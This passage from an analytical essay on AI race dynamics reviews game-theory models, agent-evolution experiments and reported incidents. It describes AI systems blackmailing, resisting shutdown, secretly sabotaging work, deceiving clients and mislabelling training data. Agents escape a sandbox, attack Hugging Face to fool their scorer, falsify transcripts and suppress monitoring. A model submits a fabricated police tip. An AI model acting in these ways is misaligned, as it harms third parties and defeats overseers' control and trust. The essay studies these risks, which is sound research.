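Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. In their model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. They suggest that outside evaluators could report on companies' unreleased AI models. Their result is probably the better guide to the current industry, because developers watch each other and adjust their plans, while teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once.

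### One careful lab and a rule for everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference coordination could make. In its model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

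| Who slows down | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab | Not the same for every lab | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, by as much as benefits them jointly | 69 months | 6% |

A lab deciding alone takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds, and it also hopes to beat its rivals to the prize. When one lab slows down, the others slow only a little, so a lab that follows a rule alone achieves about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if every lab had to follow it.

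In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, and that even if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the labs would race faster.

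These percentages illustrate a scenario and do not predict the real risk. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

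Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that if losing control of AI would be bad enough, a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's own interest. By contrast, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to race.

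A simplified game shows how both can be right. Two equally capable countries want a prize worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which each country loses C. Roussel and colleagues use the same 15% risk. A country that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. The table gives the first country's expected result.

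| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| First country races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing is worthwhile only while C, the harm from a catastrophe, is below about 2.3 times the value of the prize. If the rival races, racing and pausing both carry the same expected loss of 0.15C, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. With a high enough C, both countries would keep a moratorium they trusted, but neither would be the first to stop racing.

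The cancellation assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each country's project had its own 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with both racing would be about 28%. A country that put C above about 2.8 would then do better to stop even if its rival carried on. Tan's assumption fits a race that ends with the first deployment, but it fits less well if several countries keep running dangerous systems, since each one adds to the risk.

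Governments also act on their estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues think this estimate is rising, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe. The poll is evidence about voters, who may have little influence on military planning.

### Does competition make catastrophe inevitable?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains one of the strongest versions of the claim. It treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This "structurally locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium", but only because each country in the model cares more about being ahead than about being safe. The simplified game above is also a prisoner's dilemma, but only when C is below 2.3.

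Tan's result is among the bleakest, but Tan still finds two ways out of the race. The first is to make developers liable for twice the loss a single player would suffer in the catastrophe, though no company could pay that much, which is also a problem with Aguirre's strict liability. The second is to share the prize. If the winner in the simplified game had to give the loser half, a country whose rival was racing would have an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C whether it raced or paused, so it would have no reason to race.

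None of these selection or racing models makes catastrophe inevitable regardless of what people do. Their results depend on the rewards, the penalties and what the competitors can see. One objection is that the governments able to change these incentives are competing too. This is a serious objection, but it is a prediction about politics that the models cannot test, because they take the incentives as given. It is also weaker against the kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, which needs no government enforcement. Each firm slows down for the sake of its own profits, as long as the danger is high enough and the firm would find out in time if its rival sped up.

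## Experiments on AI agents under competition and threat of replacement

Hendrycks expects competition to spread harmful traits among AI systems, while Boudry and Friederich answer that the result depends on what people reward. Mathematical models cannot show how real language models respond to a given reward, so researchers have begun to have language models compete in simulations. Other researchers have tested how a single model behaves when it receives information that it is about to be replaced.

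### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which 20 AI agents sold answers to arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, a program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The prompts therefore varied, new ones resembled their parents, and profitable ones left more descendants, which meets Lewontin's conditions.

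The researchers tried two payment rules. Under one, a wrong answer cost 500 units and producing text was free, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Under the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it produced (a token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). At first, the average agent used 309 tokens per problem and lost 209 units a round, a rate that would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents.

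Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though the market put no price on it. Language models multiply large numbers more reliably when they write out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than the market. Charging for tokens removed the agents that wrote out the steps, and those agents had produced most of the correct answers.

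No agent needed a motive for this to happen. Nobody told the agents how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. Some rewritten prompts happened to discourage agents from working, and those survived. By the end, prompts in the token market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

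The neutral condition tests whether rewriting alone could explain the changes. A model asked to vary a prompt might habitually add advice to work carefully, which would raise accuracy without any selection. In terms of the Price equation, the neutral condition estimates the mutation term. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in this condition, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from rewriting, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute that market's increase in token use to selection. The evidence that selection caused the collapse in the second market is stronger, because any effect of rewriting was probably in the opposite direction.

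This result weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that selection is unlikely to make AI selfish without anyone noticing and that deception needs a prior motive. Within 25 rounds, a population of agents without any motive became cheap to run and nearly useless to its customers. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour. But the experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich's main point, since the same agents became highly accurate when mistakes cost money.

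The token market was also unusually lax, because its customers paid in full for wrong answers and never went elsewhere. Most real buyers care about both price and quality, a combination the researchers did not test. If both charges had applied, an agent with the first market's final averages would have lost 373 units a round, and one with the second market's would have lost 510. Selection would then probably have favoured accuracy. The danger is greatest where buyers can see what an answer costs but cannot tell whether it is right. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers had adjusted some of its settings in a pilot.

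### Competing for an audience

Companies also train models directly on what people like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) imitated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

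Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%. Llama's social media posts were the exception. They became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so pleasing an audience does not always make a model less truthful.

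The extra persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least in sales. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56% of the time. They did not buy anything, so they could not discover that a product differed from its description and avoid that seller in the future.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of what it could really do. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' public statements, and a separate auditor compared those statements with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent could review it and rewrite its own instructions.

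Rewriting helped the agents win. When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it.

The experiment does not establish this. Before any rewriting, each of the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so competition strengthened existing deception. The "evolution" was a single revision by each agent, with no population in which successful agents replaced others. To test whether deception was stable, the researchers would have had to introduce a few honest bidders into a population of liars and see whether honesty spread.

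It is also unclear whether honest bidders could have won. When the researchers told agents to favour honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but the auditor counted an average of more than five false claims per session from it, more than without that guidance. The client could not check references or refuse to pay for bad work, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation.

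### Cooperation across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment centered on reputation. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give away some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. Everyone gained if all were generous, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping what it had. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

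Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and several groups based on Gemini 1.5 Flash began to cooperate and then stopped. Even among the Claude agents, cooperation developed in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, while in the other two it gave away 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that small initial differences can determine whether a population learns to cooperate.

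When agents could pay to punish others, the Claude groups did better still. The Gemini groups punished each other in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment had no neutral condition, so the Claude agents may have become generous because Claude tends to write more generous strategies each time, regardless of which strategies succeed. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and also warn that cooperation between AI agents can harm people. For example, agents that represent competing companies might agree to keep prices high, and Hendrycks would call such agents selfish.

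### Threatening to replace a model

Agents that lost their place in these competitions could do nothing about it, whereas tests of self-preservation give a model some means of resisting. The best-known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models in a fictional company with access to its emails. A model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the employee behind the decision was having an affair.

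*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) describes tests of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert, leaving an executive to die. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived" and explained that its scenarios forced models to choose between failure and harm. At a real company, an employee or an AI agent could usually appeal to somebody else.

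Blackmail is much rarer across a wider range of situations. *Agentic Misalignment* looked for the worst that models would do under pressure, whereas *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 scenarios. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 resorted to blackmail at rates of about 1% or less, but resisted shutdown at rates between 13% and 21%. In 41% of the scenarios, none of the 21 models did anything risky. The figure of 96% is therefore evidence of what models could do in a scenario designed to put them under pressure, but little evidence of how often they would do it in an office.

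The research group Palisade tested resistance to shutdown more directly. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models interfered with the script and carried on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that resistance fell when Palisade told the models that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction, but that Grok 4 still intervened about 90% of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that future systems would resist even if this led to an existential catastrophe.

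"Resistance" can also mean very different things. *SurvAIval* (2026) sorts self-preserving behaviour into four forms:

- Open: the agent argues, pleads or proposes alternatives.
- Delay: it stalls or hands the decision back to a person.
- Covert: it misreports what it has done or deliberately performs badly.
- Intervention: it acts on the mechanism that would remove it, for instance by cancelling the shutdown.

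*SurvAIval* separately records whether the shutdown still happens. Operators remain in control if an agent objects but then complies, but not if it stalls indefinitely, even politely. In some tests, agents facing shutdown or replacement have also copied themselves.

### What changed in newer models

Anthropic has since trained its models to behave better in the blackmail test. The Next Web (2026) reports a blackmail rate of zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which was released in October 2025. This is a success for the breeder's approach, in which developers notice a bad trait and remove it.

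However, a blackmail rate of zero on a known test can be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 partly on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation.

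Lynch and colleagues also searched for new kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, a research agent had objected to an experiment on another AI but had to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, although several openly interfered without permission. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't rank the models fairly. In the sabotaged runs, the agent deceived its operators because it objected to what they were doing, although its own survival was not at stake.

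Another of their experiments tested AI judges, which developers use to sort training examples. The judges read conversations in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether the model had complied. The correct label was always that it had not. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, and 3% of the time when told that the wrong label would do so. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors, at 11% and 1%, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Opus 4.8's error rate to about 7%.

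This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, except that the judge was protecting the values of future models, not necessarily its own. It also complicates the idea that people are still the breeders. If AI judges decide which examples shape the next model, and choose them to steer how that model turns out, the judges do part of the selecting. People can still check some of the labels, but they use AI judges because there are too many to check them all.

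### Strategy or imitation

Researchers disagree about why models resist replacement. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that the models that resorted to blackmail "calculated it as the optimal path" rather than stumbling into it. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to do so, acknowledged that its plan could be considered blackmail, and decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it. Omohundro's theory predicts this reasoning, and *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that other researchers have also interpreted resistance to shutdown as instrumental convergence.

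Estep finds imitation a simpler explanation. Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence for a similar view. They think a model whose safety training does not cover a situation may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

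Training can also make a model more self-preserving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that explained why an AI's continued operation mattered. The models then argued for their own survival in longer simulated conversations about shutdown and replacement. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation even though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. Text examples can therefore produce this behaviour without a fixed final goal, but the experiment cannot show that ordinary models acquired it the same way.

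Both explanations may be right. Stories contain characters who scheme to achieve their goals, so a model could learn strategic reasoning by imitating them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while similar examples that included the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. This suggests that the reasons a model learns affect its actions, though the reasoning it writes down does not always accurately describe how it reached a decision.

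A better test would vary whether survival helps the agent achieve its goal. If an agent learned that its replacement would pursue the same goal at least as well, a purely strategic agent would have no reason to resist, but one acting out a story about a threatened machine might resist anyway. The difference matters to developers because better training data may be enough to correct an imitated habit, while strategic resistance could reappear whenever a capable agent had a long task and expected to get away with it.

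### From the laboratory to an ecosystem

None of these experiments reproduced the ecosystem scenario. In the arithmetic market, the researchers' own program did all the copying, and the agents could not influence it. The researchers also set the prices and paid for the computing power. The self-preservation tests had no generations, so an agent that avoided shutdown left no descendants to inherit whatever had helped it.

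The market does support one step in the argument of Müller and colleagues. Selection can quickly change how language-model agents behave, including traits that nobody meant to select, no matter who copies the agents. If escaped agents competed for scarce computing power, they would be under some of the same pressure as agents that paid for tokens, and traits that used computing power without helping an agent to spread would tend to disappear. Care for accuracy could be one of these traits, unless the agent had to earn its computing power from customers who checked its work.

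The experiments provide much less evidence about whether obedience would wear away, a central point in Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues. Only the prompts evolved in the arithmetic market, so the underlying model kept all its safety training throughout. Escaped systems that could alter their own parameters might lose that training, or might keep it for a long time because it did not affect their spread.

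Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by copying only the agents that survive shutdown attempts. Suppose 1% of agents start with prompts that help them survive 90% of attempts, while the rest survive 50%. If copies of the survivors replaced the agents lost in each round, the resistant agents would be a majority after eight rounds. This assumes that the prompts pass on the trait reliably and that resistance works. But much of the resistance in current tests consists of pleading or stalling, which operators can ignore.

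Even that experiment would leave out much of what matters in an ecosystem. Agents in the sandbox that Müller and colleagues recommend could not rent servers, earn money or manipulate the public. Escaped agents would need abilities like these to spread, and would face people trying to stop them.

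## Incidents with AI agents in real use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into another company's computers. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Most of this happened in the companies' own tests, but the servers and websites were real, so the two cases provide evidence about autonomy that a simulated office cannot.

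### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

The behaviour began in training. On May 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on a shared software service, asking whether any other agent had the file. Others replied with their own notes, and the service became a message board. By the end of May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet without permission, and in June they gained administrator access to it. On July 4 their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity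 tests on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet and shared them on July 10. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

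The agents gained nothing from this. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags within the first four hours. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

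Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What the agents' reasoning shows

OpenAI and METR could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. In these, agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. Another looked for permission before running code on Hugging Face's systems. It held back until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated this as authorisation even though the third agent had no right to give it.

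Some agents refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

The transcripts partly support the theory of instrumental goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this behavior. It appeared in a test that lasted only a few days, which weakens Estep's reassurance that language models lack a lasting final goal.

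Self-preservation was much less evident. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help others. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would not have volunteered. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

### What OpenAI's staff had decided

People at OpenAI made several decisions that allowed the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody there chose to attack it. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It gave some agents far more computing effort than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the message board. It also let supposedly isolated agents share one software service. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered most internal coding work but not this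 test.

Staff also had warnings. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the crash in July, the leaders handling the response did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

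Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. It announced the incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about their activity on its internal systems. By then, the agents had been using the new message board for twelve days.

Once OpenAI responded, it stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and shut down the research model mainly responsible. By July 23 it believed it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. It also paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and told staff to halt any activity that triggered a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

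### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and avoided limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the White House and each agency involved.

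On July 18, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. It had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on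 September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder to the company that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

The human decisions in the two cases have much in common:

| | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No direct internet, but a shared service with a connection | The live internet |
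| Permission | To attack the test software | To perform tasks on random pages, with a short list of exceptions |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, but no monitoring of chains of thought | Logs that nobody checked in time |
| Time until the company recognised the harm | 9 days after the attack began | 72 days |
| Response | Stopped the test and the model, paused some training | Turned off live internet access for all internal tests |

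The models behaved differently, however. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that people had deliberately put in place. Haiku invented a witness statement, which no sensible employee would do, but nobody had blocked it from submitting the form. Software that blocked form submissions would probably have prevented the false tip. Claude's attempts to get around data restrictions are closer to the OpenAI case, since a restriction already existed.

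### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports his claim that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", which in law means a danger to the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit attributes the hack to the company's lack of safeguards.

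In the suit, Bonta attributes the agents' behaviour to business decisions, which implies that different decisions would have led to different behaviour. Taking away profits would also change what developers gain from carelessness, as would the strict liability that Aguirre proposes. But Bonta's claims are still allegations, and a ruling that OpenAI was responsible would not show that every such incident is preventable.

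OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder supports this claim, reporting that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Carelessness at one company cannot explain them all, although several companies under the same competitive pressure might make the same mistakes. OpenAI's reply also implies that it knows about the problem, which gives it more reason to prepare.

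### When AI helps to build AI

Mistakes like these could matter more as companies use AI for more of their AI development. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. If AI's share of the work kept growing, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, though Favaro and Clark of Anthropic (2026) say this is not inevitable.

OpenAI's account of the training behind the break-in shows one way delegation could go wrong before that point. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating increased during the training runs that helped produce the model behind the break-in. OpenAI's engineers were breeders in Boudry's sense, but they were selecting for a trait they did not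 want and had not noticed.

If AI systems designed the exercises and graded the results, people would be even less likely to notice. An agent that could change its own grading could also influence what the next model learned. The July agents tried to tamper with their scorer and their records, but METR found no sign that, by July 13, they had discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

People already delegate part of the checking of AI agents to AI. METR's team received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people would have had to read about 72 each per day to finish in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, although Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about 5%. OpenAI plans to have AI test its defences and eventually to have severe alerts trigger shutdowns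 automatically. Automatic monitoring makes sense when an attack spreads in hours, but it fails if agents can disable it. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

None of this shows that the process is out of human control. After the break-in, OpenAI delayed its most advanced training at what it calls "significant cost", so a company can still slow the loop when it has a strong enough reason. The delay is better evidence for Favaro and Clark's view than a forecast would be, though it involved only one company and followed an embarrassing failure.

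### Would better human decisions have been enough?

OpenAI's own figures support the view that safeguards requiring no scientific breakthrough would have helped. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, it found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Somebody could also have stopped the run on June 27, or kept the tests closed after the crash until the company understood the message board.

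There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and a detector usually does well on a case its designers have just studied. METR agreed not to assess the safeguards, so it did not confirm the claim. Even with a hundredfold reduction, about seven of the 700 attackers would still have taken part if the reduction had applied to each independently. Having far fewer partners might have stopped the attack, but finding the credentials and starting the new message board each took only one agent.

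The other reading is that the barriers failed because staff didn't know enough about their weaknesses. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody at the company knew about. When staff blocked one route, the agents found another within about a day. People can only block the routes they think of, and a more capable agent will probably find more. On this view, the staff who restarted the test on July 7 made a reasonable decision given what they knew.

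Earlier cases add some support. In September Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. Clearer labelling would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack. But Claude worked alone, hid nothing and sometimes tried to stop, and Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack.

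Milder incidents also occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions.

The two readings are largely compatible. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. People gave the agents a shared service, an impossible task and several days without supervision, and the agents' training determined what they did under those conditions. Better decisions would very probably have prevented this attack, but the most important decision was to run such agents before anyone knew whether the sandbox could contain them. People can decide differently about how much autonomy to give agents, but they cannot rely on deciding once and then correcting each flaw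 as agents find it.

### What such incidents can show about extinction

The break-in showed that AI agents can get around barriers without any person telling them to, cooperate on a large scale, and continue after writing that their actions are unauthorised. These possibilities had been theoretical, and anyone whose confidence in human control depended on ruling them out now has reason to be less confident.

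The incident provides much less evidence for the later steps of the argument. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power from anyone. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down, and Hugging Face had already locked them out. In Carlsmith's calculation, the incident is relevant to whether developers can build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. The damage was far below his threshold of $1 trillion, and the incident didn't test whether people could stop a system that was trying to disempower them.

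The incident is also weaker evidence of danger if it happened under weak supervision than if it happened under the best supervision available. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks agents like these are equally likely to be hard or easy to contain. If a company leaves its monitors off, the chance of an incident like this one might be 90% if the agents are hard to contain, and still 60% if they are easy to contain, because nobody is watching. The break-in should then raise the person's belief that containment is hard from 50% to 60%. If every safeguard had been running, and the two chances were 50% and 5%, the break-in should raise that belief to about 91%.

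No one can work out the chance of extinction by counting smaller incidents either. Aviation experts can compare near misses with crashes because they have records of both, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, so no one can learn from past cases how many break-ins or false tips usually come before one. Zhang's 2% is useful to a company that uses coding agents, but it cannot be converted into a probability of human extinction.

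The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance, because today's agents may be unable to cause one and people learn mainly about the failures they detect. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it saw were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

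## The historical record of restraining dangerous technologies

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI held back some of its training, but its rivals were free to continue theirs. People who think advanced AI is inevitable doubt that anyone could restrain the whole field. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) quotes and disputes the remark, arguing that people have restrained valuable technologies before.

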